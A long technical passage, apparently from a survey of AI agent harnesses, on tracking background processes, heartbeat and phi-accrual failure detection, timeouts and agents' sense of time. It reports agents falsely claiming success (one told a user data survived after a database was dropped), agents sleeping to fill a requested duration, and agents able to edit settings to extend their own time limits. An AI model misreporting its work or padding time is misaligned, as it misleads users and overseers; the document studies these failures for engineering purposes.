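A harness can also pass on a status that is correct but misleading. A process returns a number when it exits, and 0 conventionally means success. Yang and colleagues studied commands that prompt the user before acting, with questions such as "Delete these files?" Seven of the eight harnesses they tested close the input of a plain command when no terminal is attached, so the command receives no answer and uses a default. Of 156 such commands, 18 returned 0 without doing what the user had requested. For example, `docker system prune`, which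 normally deletes unused data after confirmation, deleted nothing. Another 12 went ahead without confirmation. In one illustration, a database script used its default, dropped a database and returned 0, and the agent told the user that the data was still there.

Leaving the input open makes commands hang instead. When the input was a terminal where nobody typed, 123 of 125 such commands waited until the test ended them. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* describes a defect in which an agent ran the text-processing program `awk` without naming a file, so `awk` waited for typed input. The agent had already given its final reply, but its process stayed alive as long as the command did. This happened to two agents in one run, for 941 and 1,461 seconds.

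Yang and colleagues also measured how much the text returned to the model matters. They gave five open-weight models 15 tasks in which a necessary command displays a question and waits for input, and ran each task three times. A detector recognized when a command was waiting and interrupted it. The model then received either a one-line notice of the interruption or a report that named the waiting program and its question. The fuller report reduced false claims of success from 20 to 8 in 225 runs.

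The models, tasks and detector were the same in both conditions, so the interface accounts for a large part of these false claims. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this failure, and the models date from 2024, so the numbers are weak evidence about current agents in ordinary work. A stronger model might guess the cause from the one-line notice.

A tool can report something clearly and still be wrong. In experiments by Li and colleagues, one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had blocked. They therefore judged every result by the state of the container instead of the tool's output. An agent can do the same by checking that a file is gone or that a server no longer responds.

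### Turns that end while a job is still running

A model that writes "I'll test the network when training has finished" without making a tool call ends its turn. Something else, such as a completion notice from the harness, a timer or a message from the user, then has to start another turn. If nothing does, the training job can finish at midnight and the network will go untested until morning.

A bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Agent background shell for monitored loops dies before first sleep interval fires*, describes a monitoring loop that still looked active after its background shell had died. A user wanted an agent to check a production system every hour during a deployment. Cursor's built-in loop command starts a background shell that sleeps for the chosen interval and then prints a line, and Cursor wakes the agent when the line appears. In version 3.6.31, the shell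 died about four minutes after it started, so the line never appeared and the agent never woke up.

Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and explained that a background shell may not survive after the agent's turn ends and the session goes idle. A copy of the loop that the user had detached from the session kept running but could not wake the agent. As a stopgap, the staff suggested that an independent scheduled job write its results to a log file, which the agent reads when the user returns. This preserves the measurements, but nobody reacts to them until then.

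The model had used the loop command as intended, so the fault was in the harness. It is easy to miss in testing because, with a one-second interval, the line appears before the session goes idle and the loop seems to work.

Some products lose jobs between sessions by design. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code never restores background shell commands when a user resumes a session. It restores some recurring tasks but doesn't make up missed runs. In a background session, an agent can run a loop by setting its own next wake-up time. If that time passes while the session's process is down, for instance after a crash, the loop stops. A note about this appears in the transcript once the session restarts, which may be many hours later.

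A resumed conversation can therefore contain a message that a job has started even though the harness no longer has an entry for it. Li and colleagues found a related problem with scheduled tasks in Claude Code. A task survived when they resumed the session in headless mode, but it did not run within 200 seconds. An agent that ended its turn and relied on that task would have kept waiting.

Scheduled jobs were also unreliable in OpenClaw. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, jobs often failed to run before an upgrade on February 10, and people often had to restart them or tell the agents to check their email. These interventions made the agents look more autonomous than they were.

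### How often agents lose a process

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Yang and colleagues' analysis of session logs from six developers at one company. The logs cover 107 interactive Claude Code sessions over three months and contain 52,953 shell commands. The agents monitored their processes often, issuing 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still alive, or about one for every 18 shell commands.

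The harness stopped 81 of the shell commands at a time limit. Of these, 27 were loops that the agent had written to wait for a build, a test pipeline or the output of a background task. An agent trying to keep track of one process can therefore create a second one that the harness has to stop. If the harness notified the agent when a job ended, most of these loops would be unnecessary.

Yang and colleagues also examined public records from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They counted calls that had not returned normally by the time the harness recorded the result, because the command had timed out, had moved to the background or was still running. These made up 0.7% of calls in harnesses that connect to commands through simple pipes and 6.0% in those that type into a persistent terminal. In the persistent-terminal group, 56% of trials had at least one such call. Much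 of this difference comes from the design of persistent terminals, which let the agent look at a command before it has finished.

These figures count occasions on which an agent could lose a process, though it probably didn't on most of them. Measuring actual losses would require comparing the operating system's process table with the harness's list and the model's last statement about each job, at the end of many ordinary sessions. None of these studies did that, so the rate of lost processes in everyday work is unknown.

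None of them measured the effect of compaction either. OpenClaw prompts its agents to save important information before it compresses the conversation, but an agent may still leave out process numbers. An experimenter could easily test this by having an agent start several background jobs, forcing a summary, and then asking the agent to list and stop them all.

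## Detecting whether a process or an agent is still alive

An agent is less likely to lose track of a job if the harness keeps a record of it outside the conversation, where compaction cannot remove it. The record can show whether the job has exited, but evidence about whether a running job will ever finish has to come from the job itself, usually as heartbeats or log entries.

### What a process registry records

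A process registry is the harness's list of the jobs it has started. In OpenDev, Bui's harness, each background command gets a seven-character ID, an entry in the registry and an output file. A separate thread copies everything the command prints into the file. One tool shows the model each job's process number, state and running time, and another returns the last 100 lines of a job's output.

A job in OpenDev starts as "running". It changes to "completed" if the process exits with code 0, to "failed" if it exits with any other code, and to "killed" if a signal ends it. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent engine with nearly the same states. To save memory, that engine keeps only a limited number of old entries, so a model that checks on a job too late may find no record of it.

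After a process ends, the operating system keeps its exit code until the parent process collects it. One test task in *AuthorityLens* (2026) requires an agent to wait for a child process in the shell that started it and write the child's actual exit code, 7, to a file. From an unrelated shell, the agent could tell that the process had ended but could not get its exit code.

An exit code can also belong to the wrong program. In the command `python train.py | tee train.log`, the program `tee` displays the training output and saves a copy. By default, the shell returns the exit code of the last program in a pipeline. If Python crashes and `tee` exits normally, the registry will show the job as completed.

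The harness may also handle a correct exit code wrongly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code treats exit code 1 as a failure except for a few commands, such as the search program `grep`, for which it usually means "no match". `pgrep`, which searches for running processes, is not one of the exceptions, so an agent that uses it to confirm that a job is gone receives a failure when the job is gone.

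Li and colleagues found no structured record for each task in agents like the one an operating system keeps for each process. OpenDev's registry is at least a partial counterpart, but the fields Bui describes do not include the job's purpose, its expected duration or how long it normally stays silent. The model could supply these in a sentence when it starts the job, and the harness could return them after compaction. An entry also has to stay in the registry until the process has actually ended. In Li and colleagues' experiment on stopping tasks, Claude Code removed the entry too early.

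If the harness has no registry, the model can keep its own in files. The prompt in *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of code-breaking by language models, tells the model to run anything slow in the background, with its output in a log file and its process ID in another file. The model can then check on the job with two commands that return immediately. One prints the last 20 lines of the log. The other uses `kill -0`, which sends no signal and only tests whether the process exists, to print "RUNNING" or "DONE". This method uses few resources and still works after compaction if the model still has the files' location. However, the second command prints "DONE" whether the job succeeded or crashed, and "RUNNING" even if the process has hung.

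### Polling and completion notices

Polling means checking a job's state repeatedly. The alternative is a completion notice, a message that the harness adds to the conversation when the job ends, which starts a new model call. The table compares the two for the overnight run, which has seven hours of training and a conversation of 100,000 tokens. At that length, each call to Claude Fable 5 costs about a dollar at full price.

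| Method | Model calls | Cost | Average delay after the job ends | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model checks every 10 minutes | 42 | $42 | 5 minutes | The allowance runs out |
| The model checks every 30 minutes | 14 | $14 | 15 minutes | The model stops checking |
| A shell command waits for the job | 1 | $1 | Seconds | The harness stops the waiting command |
| The harness sends a completion notice | 1 | $1 | Seconds | The notice never arrives |

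Caching would reduce the cost of frequent checks but would not change the ranking. Polling also relies on the model's context, since nothing prompts the model to check on a job once its context no longer contains any trace of it. With a notice, the harness keeps track of the job instead of the model.

When a foreground command in Sema Code exceeds its time limit, the engine detaches the command's shell, hands it to a background manager and opens a new shell for the next command. The job continues and keeps its output. When it ends, the engine adds a structured notice to the main agent's context. The engine also polls the job's output, less often over time, which uses a little processor time but no tokens.

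When Claude Code moves a slow foreground command to the background, it gives the model the time limit that applied, a task ID and the path of the output file. Other harnesses leave more to the model. Under a tool prompt in *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), exit code -1 means the command is still running, and the model can send an empty command to fetch more output. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source harness Pi documents no built-in way to release a running tool and return an ID for later queries. The paper suggests using an external job service or a pair of tools, one to submit a job and one to poll it.

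A shell loop can wait for a job without using tokens, but it depends on an output format that may change. In the forum post *Background command format and behavior is changing without notice*, a Cursor user describes an agent that waits for long commands by searching Cursor's output file for a line beginning with "Exited with code:". If an update changes the wording of that line, the loop never ends.

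An agent that is notified only when a job ends won't learn of problems while the job is running. Claude Code's Monitor tool, which Anthropic (2026) introduced as a replacement for such loops, runs a command in the background and adds each line of its output to the conversation as a new message. A training job that prints a line every ten seconds could produce 360 messages an hour, so the command should pass on only the lines that matter, including error messages. If it passed on only success messages, a crash would look the same as a job that had nothing to report.

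Models also have to handle results that arrive later, and newer ones seem to do this much better. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026), models wrote programs that coordinated other model instances in three simple games, such as a sealed-bid auction. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 19 of 24 trials when its program waited for each reply, but in only 9 of 24 when it had to start the instances and collect their replies later. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22 of 24 trials of the harder version. The trials were few and used an unfamiliar programming language, so the scores are weak evidence about ordinary shell jobs, but the gap between the two models is too large to be chance.

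The best arrangement is probably a completion notice with a few scheduled checks as a backup. Yang and colleagues found jobs that ended or died without any notice. In one case, the job died when its sub-agent returned, which is documented behavior for Claude Code's foreground sub-agents. Checks every two hours would add three calls to the overnight run and limit the damage from a lost notice.

### Stopping a whole process group

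A single background command often creates several processes. For example, `cd project && python train.py` runs in a shell, the shell starts Python, and Python may start four more processes to load data. Killing only the shell can leave the other processes running as orphans.

Process groups prevent this on Unix systems. The harness starts the shell in a new group, the processes that the shell starts normally join it, and a single call then sends a signal to every member. OpenDev stops a job in three steps:

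1. It sends SIGTERM to the whole group. A program can catch this signal and use it to save its work and close its files.
2. It waits five seconds.
3. If the process is still running, it sends SIGKILL, which no program can catch.

Bui gives the example of a web development server that starts other processes to watch for changed files. The group signal ends the watchers along with the server.

A five-second wait before SIGKILL is enough for most servers but may be too short for a training job. If the job needs thirty seconds to save the network's weights, SIGKILL can leave a half-written file. A stop tool could let the model set the wait, since the model may have written the training script and have this information. The cleanup command in *CryptanalysisBench* kills only the process whose ID the model saved, without first sending a signal that lets it exit cleanly. That is acceptable for a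 solver with nothing to save, but any child processes may survive.

A signal sent to a process group can also miss a process that has left the group by starting its own session, as happened with the molecular simulations in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*. Even SIGKILL may take effect late, because a process waiting for a disk or network drive may not end until the wait is over. A harness should therefore check that the processes are gone before it reports success.

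An agent can also stop more processes than it should, and several tasks in *AuthorityLens* test for this. One requires the agent to end two worker processes in a group but leave a second group, the shell and an observing process running. Codex users, however, can't be this selective with `/stop`. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, `/ps` lists each background terminal with up to three recent lines of output, and `/stop` ends all of the session's background terminals, so using it to stop a web server would also end a training job running in another terminal.

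*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule meant to prevent orphaned processes, which requires a parent to stop its children and wait for them to end before it exits. A parent that crashes cannot follow this rule. Even in an orderly exit, the parent must be able to forcibly kill a child that ignores the request to stop, or the parent will wait forever.

### Suspecting a silent process

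A harness can detect a crash with certainty when it is the parent of a process on the same machine, because the operating system reports the exit. It gets no such report when a job is on another machine that loses power or its network connection. The operating system also doesn't report a hang, because the process still exists. In these cases, the harness has to infer a problem from the absence of output or other signals.

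The basic failure detector uses a timer. The job sends a heartbeat at a fixed interval, and the monitor restarts its timer whenever one arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, the monitor suspects that the job has failed. If a heartbeat arrives after that, the monitor withdraws the suspicion. With a heartbeat every minute and a limit of three minutes, the monitor detects a crash two to three minutes after it happens.

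Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, described the quality of failure detectors with two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness concerns missed failures, and strong completeness requires that every working process eventually and permanently suspects every process that crashes. Accuracy concerns false alarms, and strong accuracy requires that no process is suspected before it crashes. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a detector that always suspects every process is complete and one that never suspects any is accurate.

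If messages can take arbitrarily long, no detector can guarantee that it will detect every failure and never declare a live process dead. Suppose a training job runs on a rented machine. One night the machine loses power at 2:00. Another night it works normally, but from 2:00 the network delays its heartbeats for longer than the monitor's limit. The monitor receives the same messages on both nights until the limit expires, so it reports the same result, which is wrong on one of them. A longer limit does not solve the problem because the delay could be longer still, and a monitor that waits forever never detects the power failure.

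Chandra and Toueg therefore defined weaker forms of accuracy. Under eventual strong accuracy, the detector may make mistakes for a while, but from some point on it no longer suspects any working process. A detector can achieve this by raising its time limit for a process each time it wrongly suspects that process. If delays have an upper bound, even an unknown one, the limit eventually exceeds it and the false alarms stop.

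They also proved that a group of processes can reach agreement using a detector that keeps making mistakes, provided the detector meets certain weak conditions. This works because a false suspicion delays their algorithm but never leads to a wrong decision. Agents can also tolerate false suspicions if the response does little harm. A false alarm costs about a dollar if the model responds by reading the log, but it can waste seven hours of training if the harness responds by killing the job.

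A monitor can also settle whether a silent job is alive by killing it. An agent should do this, or cut off the job's access to shared files, before starting a replacement. Otherwise a job that was only slow may overwrite the replacement's results.

A gap in a job's signals can also occur because the monitor itself was paused. When a laptop sleeps, the job and the monitor both pause, and a monitor that compares clock times on waking would flag every job as possibly dead. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's supervisor, a background service that runs sessions without a terminal, reconnects to its sessions after sleep and does not count the gap as idle time.

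### Measuring suspicion with the phi accrual detector

A fixed limit treats a minute of silence the same way for a job that reports every second and for one that reports irregularly. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed a detector that learns a job's rhythm and outputs a level of suspicion instead of a yes or no. The level is

phi(t) = -log10 P(the next heartbeat arrives later than t)

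where t is the time since the last heartbeat. The detector estimates the probability from recent gaps between heartbeats, which it assumes follow a normal distribution. A phi of 1 means that a working job would stay silent this long in one gap out of 10, a phi of 2 means one in 100, and a phi of 3 means one in 1,000.

In the overnight run, the training script might send a heartbeat after every 100 steps. Suppose the recent gaps average 60 seconds, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Phi then rises as follows:

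| Seconds since the last heartbeat | Probability of a longer gap | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 80 | 0.023 | 1.6 |
| 90 | 0.0013 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 4.5 |
| 120 | 0.000000001 | 9.0 |

For a less regular job with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, two minutes of silence would give a phi of only 1.6.

At a phi threshold of 3, which the regular job reaches after 91 seconds, each gap has a one in 1,000 chance of setting off a false alarm. Seven hours of training contain 420 gaps, so the chance of at least one false alarm a night is about one in three. If the job really hangs on one night in twenty, about nine alarms in ten will be false, so phi should not be read as the probability that the job is dead. For a job this regular, raising the threshold to 8 makes false alarms extremely rare and delays detection by only 25 seconds.

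These numbers hold only if the gaps follow a normal distribution, and those of training jobs often do not. The script might stop every few hours to test the network and send nothing for ten minutes. Suppose the detector's last 200 gaps include one such pause. The average gap is then about 63 seconds and the standard deviation about 39 seconds. Ten minutes into the next test, phi is about 42, which means the formula assigns a probability of one in 10^42 to a gap that occurred once in the last 200.

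A normal distribution cannot describe gaps between heartbeats that are usually one minute and sometimes ten, so more data will not fix this. The script can instead keep sending heartbeats during the test, or announce beforehand that it may be silent for the next ten minutes.

### Heartbeats that carry progress

Programmers often send heartbeats from a separate thread, which runs alongside the main work. The heartbeats then arrive regularly, even while the program tests the network, so the detector can use a short time limit. But if the main thread waits forever for a stalled download, the heartbeat thread usually keeps sending on time. Its signals prove that the process exists, gets processor time and can reach the monitor, but not that training is progressing.

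A heartbeat sent by the main training loop shows that the loop is running. A progress heartbeat also includes measurements. For the training job, these could be the step count, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), the accuracy on held-out images and the longest expected wait before the next heartbeat. For an agent fixing a program, the number of passing tests would be more informative than the number of commands it has run.

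| Sign | What it shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The process is in the process table | It has not exited and disappeared | It may be hung |
| A separate thread sends heartbeats | The process is running and can communicate | The main work may have stopped |
| The step count rises | The training loop is running | The network may not be learning |
| Accuracy on held-out images rises | The network is learning | The job may be too slow to finish by morning |

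The step count can also be used to forecast when a job will finish. Suppose training needs 42,000 steps. After two hours at 6,000 steps an hour, 30,000 remain, which will take another five hours. If another program then takes part of the processor and heartbeats arrive every 90 seconds instead of every 60, the remaining steps will take seven and a half hours, and the job will miss its eight-hour deadline by an hour and a half. A phi detector would raise no lasting alarm, because it would soon adjust to the longer interval. A harness that compares the step count with the deadline could warn the model soon after the slowdown begins, nearly six hours before the deadline.

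Reading the log is the simplest way to check a job's progress without changing the job, but a job may still be running when its log is quiet. Many programs hold back their output and write it in large blocks when they are not connected to a terminal. In Bui's first version of OpenDev, some programs therefore showed no output until they ended. OpenDev now runs background commands in a simulated terminal and turns off output buffering for Python.

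### Scheduled wake-ups

In OpenClaw and Prime Agent, the harness by Karten and colleagues, a "heartbeat" is a scheduled prompt that wakes the agent. Claude Code has the same function under other names. Its CronCreate tool schedules a single or recurring prompt within the current session, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*.

In a failure detector, a worker sends heartbeats to a monitor, which treats a missing heartbeat as a warning. A scheduled prompt goes the other way, from a timer to the agent, so the agent can hang unnoticed while the timer keeps firing. The prompt works as a failure detector only if something also checks that the agent answers it in time.

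Scheduled prompts are also useful because they can start a new turn after the model has ended its own. But each wake-up is a full model call. Waking the model every half hour for eight hours takes 16 calls, which would cost $16 of the $50 allowance if the conversation is 100,000 tokens long. Claude Code's `/loop` command lets the model choose the time of its next wake-up if the user sets no interval. The model could wait an hour while training is going well and ten minutes after a warning, but the schedule then depends on the model's judgment.

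Prime Agent has two other ways to keep an agent working. An agent given a goal continues until it marks the goal complete. In autonomous mode, the harness runs a test after each turn and starts another turn if the test fails, within limits on turns, tokens and time. For the overnight run, the test could check that the results file exists and contains an accuracy for tonight's network. Autonomous mode is stronger than a wake-up because the agent cannot end the work just by declaring it finished.

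### Who should send, who should listen

The training job is the best source of progress signals because it produces the measurements, and the model can add a few lines to the training script to send them. The model should not be the main source of signals about its own progress, since it cannot report its own stalls or reliably notice its own misunderstandings. When progress is measured by passing tests, the harness should run the tests and count how many pass.

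The harness is better suited than the model to monitoring routine signals because it can compare timestamps every second without using tokens, and it keeps running while the model waits. But the harness can also fail, so something else has to monitor it.

In Claude Code's background sessions, a supervisor restarts a session's process if it exits unexpectedly. A session can also stop responding, for example when the computer goes to sleep in the middle of a reply. Anthropic's documentation says that such a session is restarted when the user opens it, so a session that hangs at midnight may stay that way until morning. The supervisor can stall too, and the user then has to restart it.

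When a session restarts, background shell commands that the main agent started carry over to the new process, but running monitors stop. After an overnight crash, the training job could therefore continue with no monitor watching its log.

The supervisor also stops a session about an hour after it finishes its turn if no user is attached. A running monitor or a pending scheduled task prevents this, but the documentation does not list ordinary background commands as doing so. An agent that ends its turn while a training job is running is therefore safer if it has scheduled a check.

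A script outside the harness can also monitor sessions. Claude Code reports session states in a machine-readable format, where "blocked" means that a session needs something from the user and "done" means that it has finished its turn. A script could message the user if the agent stops at a permission request. It should not treat "done" as the end of the task, because a background job may still be running. Prime Agent's "running" state needs similar care because it covers any turn or tool operation, which would include a tool call that has hung.

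The model becomes useful when a signal is late or unusual. A timer can detect that a script has produced no output for ten minutes, but the last lines of the log may show whether it was starting a test, retrying a download or waiting for a password. The model can use those lines to decide whether to wait, fix the connection or restart the job with a different command. It can also recognize a failure in a job that appears to be progressing, for instance when the step count keeps rising but the loss has become "nan", the marker for an invalid number.

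A detector with levels of suspicion allows this division of work. At a phi of 3, the harness could wake the model with the registry entry and the last 20 lines of the log. For the regular training job, false alarms at this level would cost about 42 cents a night on average. At a phi of 8, the harness could also alert the user. Killing the job automatically would require stronger evidence because, as the ten-minute test shows, phi can be badly wrong when a job's timing changes.

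## Timeouts and the agent's sense of time

A timeout needs only a clock and a time limit, so it is simpler than a failure detector, which flags a job as possibly failed after missed heartbeats. A timeout also catches jobs that keep sending heartbeats but never finish. The hard part is choosing the limit, because that requires estimating how long healthy work takes.

### Limits on a command, a turn and a run

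A harness can set a time limit on a single command, a turn (everything from one prompt to the model's final reply) or the whole run. A limit on each command ends a stalled download, but stopping an agent that runs hundreds of short commands to no purpose takes a limit on the turn. If scheduled prompts keep starting new turns, only a limit on the run will end the work. AWS's guidance page *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows* recommends limits on individual functions, whole workflows and sessions that are waiting for a user.

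The harness also has to limit how long it waits for the model's replies. In an example settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic sets this limit to 20 minutes and the default limit for shell commands to 5 minutes.

An inner limit has to fit inside what remains of the outer one. Suppose the overnight run lasts from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and at 5:15 the agent starts the tests with a limit of one hour. If the tests hang, the run's limit expires first, and the agent has no chance to report what happened. To keep 15 minutes for the report, it can give the tests at most 30 minutes. In general:

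command limit = the smallest of (preferred limit, time left in the turn − reserve, time left in the run − reserve)

Retries count toward the limit too, so those 30 minutes leave time for only one 20-minute attempt. It also helps to pass on a deadline, such as 5:45, instead of a duration. If the tests wait ten minutes in a queue, a 30-minute limit that begins when they start would end at 5:55 instead of 5:45.

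Outer limits can also be too short. If a harness ends every run after 30 minutes, a 40-minute build can never finish, whatever timeout the model sets for the command.

### Choosing the limit

A short time limit kills healthy jobs, and a long one wastes time on hung ones. A limit on the whole overnight training job can't work well. Training takes seven of the eight hours, so any limit that lets a healthy job finish leaves too little time for a second attempt.

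The agent can instead split the training into 42 segments of 1,000 steps. Each segment normally takes ten minutes and ends by saving the network's weights. A shell script runs the segments in sequence without using any tokens and applies a time limit to each. If a segment exceeds its limit, the script kills it and restarts it from the last saved weights.

Killing a segment at a limit of L minutes loses L minutes, whether the segment was hung or only slow. If the job hangs on one night in twenty, the expected loss per night is roughly

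0.05 × L + 42 × q(L) × L

where q(L) is the chance that a healthy segment takes longer than L minutes. The table uses invented values of q for a job whose segments occasionally slow down because another program needs the processor.

| Limit per segment | Chance that a healthy segment takes longer | Minutes lost to hangs | Minutes lost by killing healthy segments | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
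| 12 minutes | 1% | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 15 minutes | 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001% | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Twenty minutes is the best of these limits. Thirty minutes costs only slightly more, but twelve minutes costs about five times as much, so a developer who is unsure should choose the longer limit. AWS also advises rounding limits up so that they don't end healthy work early.

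The deadline sets an upper bound on the timeout. The agent has one spare hour in the night and needs part of it to prepare the data, run the tests and write the report. If that leaves 25 minutes, a single hang makes the results late with a 30-minute timeout but not with a 20-minute one.

The formula assumes that the script saves the weights. If it doesn't, a false alarm throws away all the training so far, and the limit should be much longer. The formula also assumes that slow segments are independent of each other. If another program is slowing down the whole machine, the next attempt will probably exceed the limit too, and the script could keep killing the same healthy segment until morning. The script should therefore raise the limit after a kill, or wake the model after the second one.

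### What happens when the limit expires

A harness doesn't have to kill a command at its limit. Claude Code and Sema Code move slow foreground commands to the background instead. (An unofficial reference hosted by Mintlify has Claude Code killing such commands. This conflicts with the tests by Yang and colleagues and may describe an older version.)

Moving a command to the background limits only how long the model waits. The command can still hang indefinitely, so it needs a second, longer limit on its total running time. For a build, the harness might return control to the model after two minutes and kill the process after thirty.

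Claude Code can use tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools through a common protocol. According to Anthropic's release notes for November 2026, if such a server runs a call as a long task, Claude Code moves the call to the background right away, without waiting for the first limit.

The model can also choose the limit. In Claude Code, a shell command times out after two minutes by default, and the model can request more time, up to a maximum that the operator configures. The model can therefore allow longer for a full test suite than for a list of files, and the maximum caps how long a command can run if the model misjudges. However, an agent that can edit its own settings file may be able to extend its own limit, because, according to Anthropic's documentation, most changes to the file reach a running session as soon as someone saves it.

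### Working for a requested time

A model that sets limits and plans around deadlines needs some sense of time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested agents' sense of time in *AgentTime*, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to programming, office work on a computer and research projects. They added an instruction to the end of each task that began "Please work on this task for a full {N} {unit}" and asked the agent to do its best over that period.

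Each agent worked on each task three times, with a different requested time for each run. Each requested time was usually four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and let the agents decide when to stop. The only limit was a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest requested time, which 41 runs reached. A timer outside the agent's container measured each run. Agents could read the time through their ordinary tools, and on the exam questions, which came without tools, the researchers gave them a clock.

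A run counts as on time if its length is within 5% of the request. The researchers also report a typical deviation. For each run they take the factor by which the runtime missed the request, so 10 minutes and 40 minutes are both twofold misses of a 20-minute request. The deviation is the geometric mean of these factors:

deviation = exp(mean of |ln(runtime / request)|)

A perfect score is 1.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Deviation | Runtime when asked for 16 times as long |
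|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9 times as long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0 times as long |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1 times as long |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about a third of the requested time. It adjusted more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimization problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns on the shortest requests. On a 75-second request, finishing four seconds late puts an agent outside the 5% band.

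*AgentTime* asked agents to work for a full period, whereas the user of the overnight run sets a deadline. An agent that finishes by 2 a.m. and stops has met that deadline, although *AgentTime* would count it as early. The overruns matter more for timeouts. At least a third of each agent's runs went more than 5% over the requested time, so an agent under a hard limit should be given an earlier deadline than the harness enforces.

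To separate the model from the harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. They compared 98 runs in each combination:

| Model | On time in Claude Code | On time in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 61% |

Astra did much better than Fable in both harnesses, but its on-time runs fell by more than half in Claude Code. The model affected how strongly runtime responds to the request more than the harness did. On a scale where 0 means no response and 1 means a proportional one, changing the model shifted the response by about 0.7, and changing the harness shifted it by about 0.15.

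The swapped runs went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, and this may explain part of Astra's loss. In Codex, Astra was on time in 12 of 20 question runs with a direct connection and in 7 of the same 20 through OpenRouter.

One of the swapped runs shows why a clock tool is not enough. Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, saying it wanted to pace itself against the limit, and answered five minutes later. Fable generally did most of its thinking before it checked the clock, and then counted from that first reading. A harness could correct the count by putting the start time in the first prompt, but that would not have shortened the ten minutes of thinking, because new text reaches the model only between calls. Shortening it would have required a limit on the length of a single reply.

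### Waiting until the time is up

An agent can finish a run on time without working for all of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko looked at what agents were doing near the end of their runs. In 158 Astra runs with classifiable transcripts, the agent explicitly slept after it appeared to have finished in 14 and re-checked earlier work in 74. All 14 were among Astra's 49 on-time runs on agentic tasks rather than exam questions, and it was still doing new work near the end in only 11 of those 49. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 on-time agentic runs. Fable had only 4 such runs and kept working to the end of each, though on one exam question it had its answer after about 20 seconds and then kept calling the clock until the 75 seconds had passed.

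If an agent sleeps or re-checks its work to fill a requested hour, the user will probably assume that it needed the full hour, and a rented machine costs money in the meantime. Sleeping uses hardly any tokens, and re-checking may improve the result. But for nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same on the longest request as on the shortest, and its score rose for only about a quarter. An agent that stopped early and said so would often have served the user better.

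Sleeping can also be the right choice, for example while a training job is running. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.141.0-alpha.3* (2026), Codex CLI gained a tool in June 2026 for pausing a run. To tell a useful pause from an idle one, a harness can check whether the agent still has jobs running. If it has none, the harness could ask the model whether the task is finished.

### Forecasting and remembering durations

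A model that sets a time limit is forecasting how long the task will take. In a separate experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how many minutes a task would take it, then measured a fresh run of the same task with no requested duration. Sol's forecasts were too high 83% of the time, Astra's 66% and Fable's 63%. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median runtime was 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable. Astra had kept to requested times well but was much worse at predicting its own runtimes.

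When setting a timeout from a forecast, overestimating is safer than underestimating, because a generous limit does no harm unless the job hangs. But over a third of Fable's forecasts were not too high, and a limit equal to the forecast would have cut off most of those runs. A limit of three or four times the forecast would be more sensible. These figures are for whole tasks, and single commands such as a build may be easier to forecast because the agent can often see how long the previous build took, but *AgentTime* did not test that.

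Older models made larger errors. Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate the duration of 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, often because they predicted minutes for work that took seconds. Two small open-weight models tended to underestimate, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

Garikaparthi also built 11 pairs of tasks in which the harder-looking task was faster. GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task in only 2 of them, which suggests that it judged by apparent difficulty. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. Afterward, GPT-4o estimated that runs lasting ten minutes had taken 30 seconds.

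An early study for *AgentTime* shows how a model can seem to forecast well by luck. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both gave roughly the same forecast, an hour and a half, for most of a set of programming tasks. Opus looked accurate because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5 minutes. The three newer models gave longer forecasts for longer tasks, which looks like progress, although they were also tested on a more varied set of tasks.

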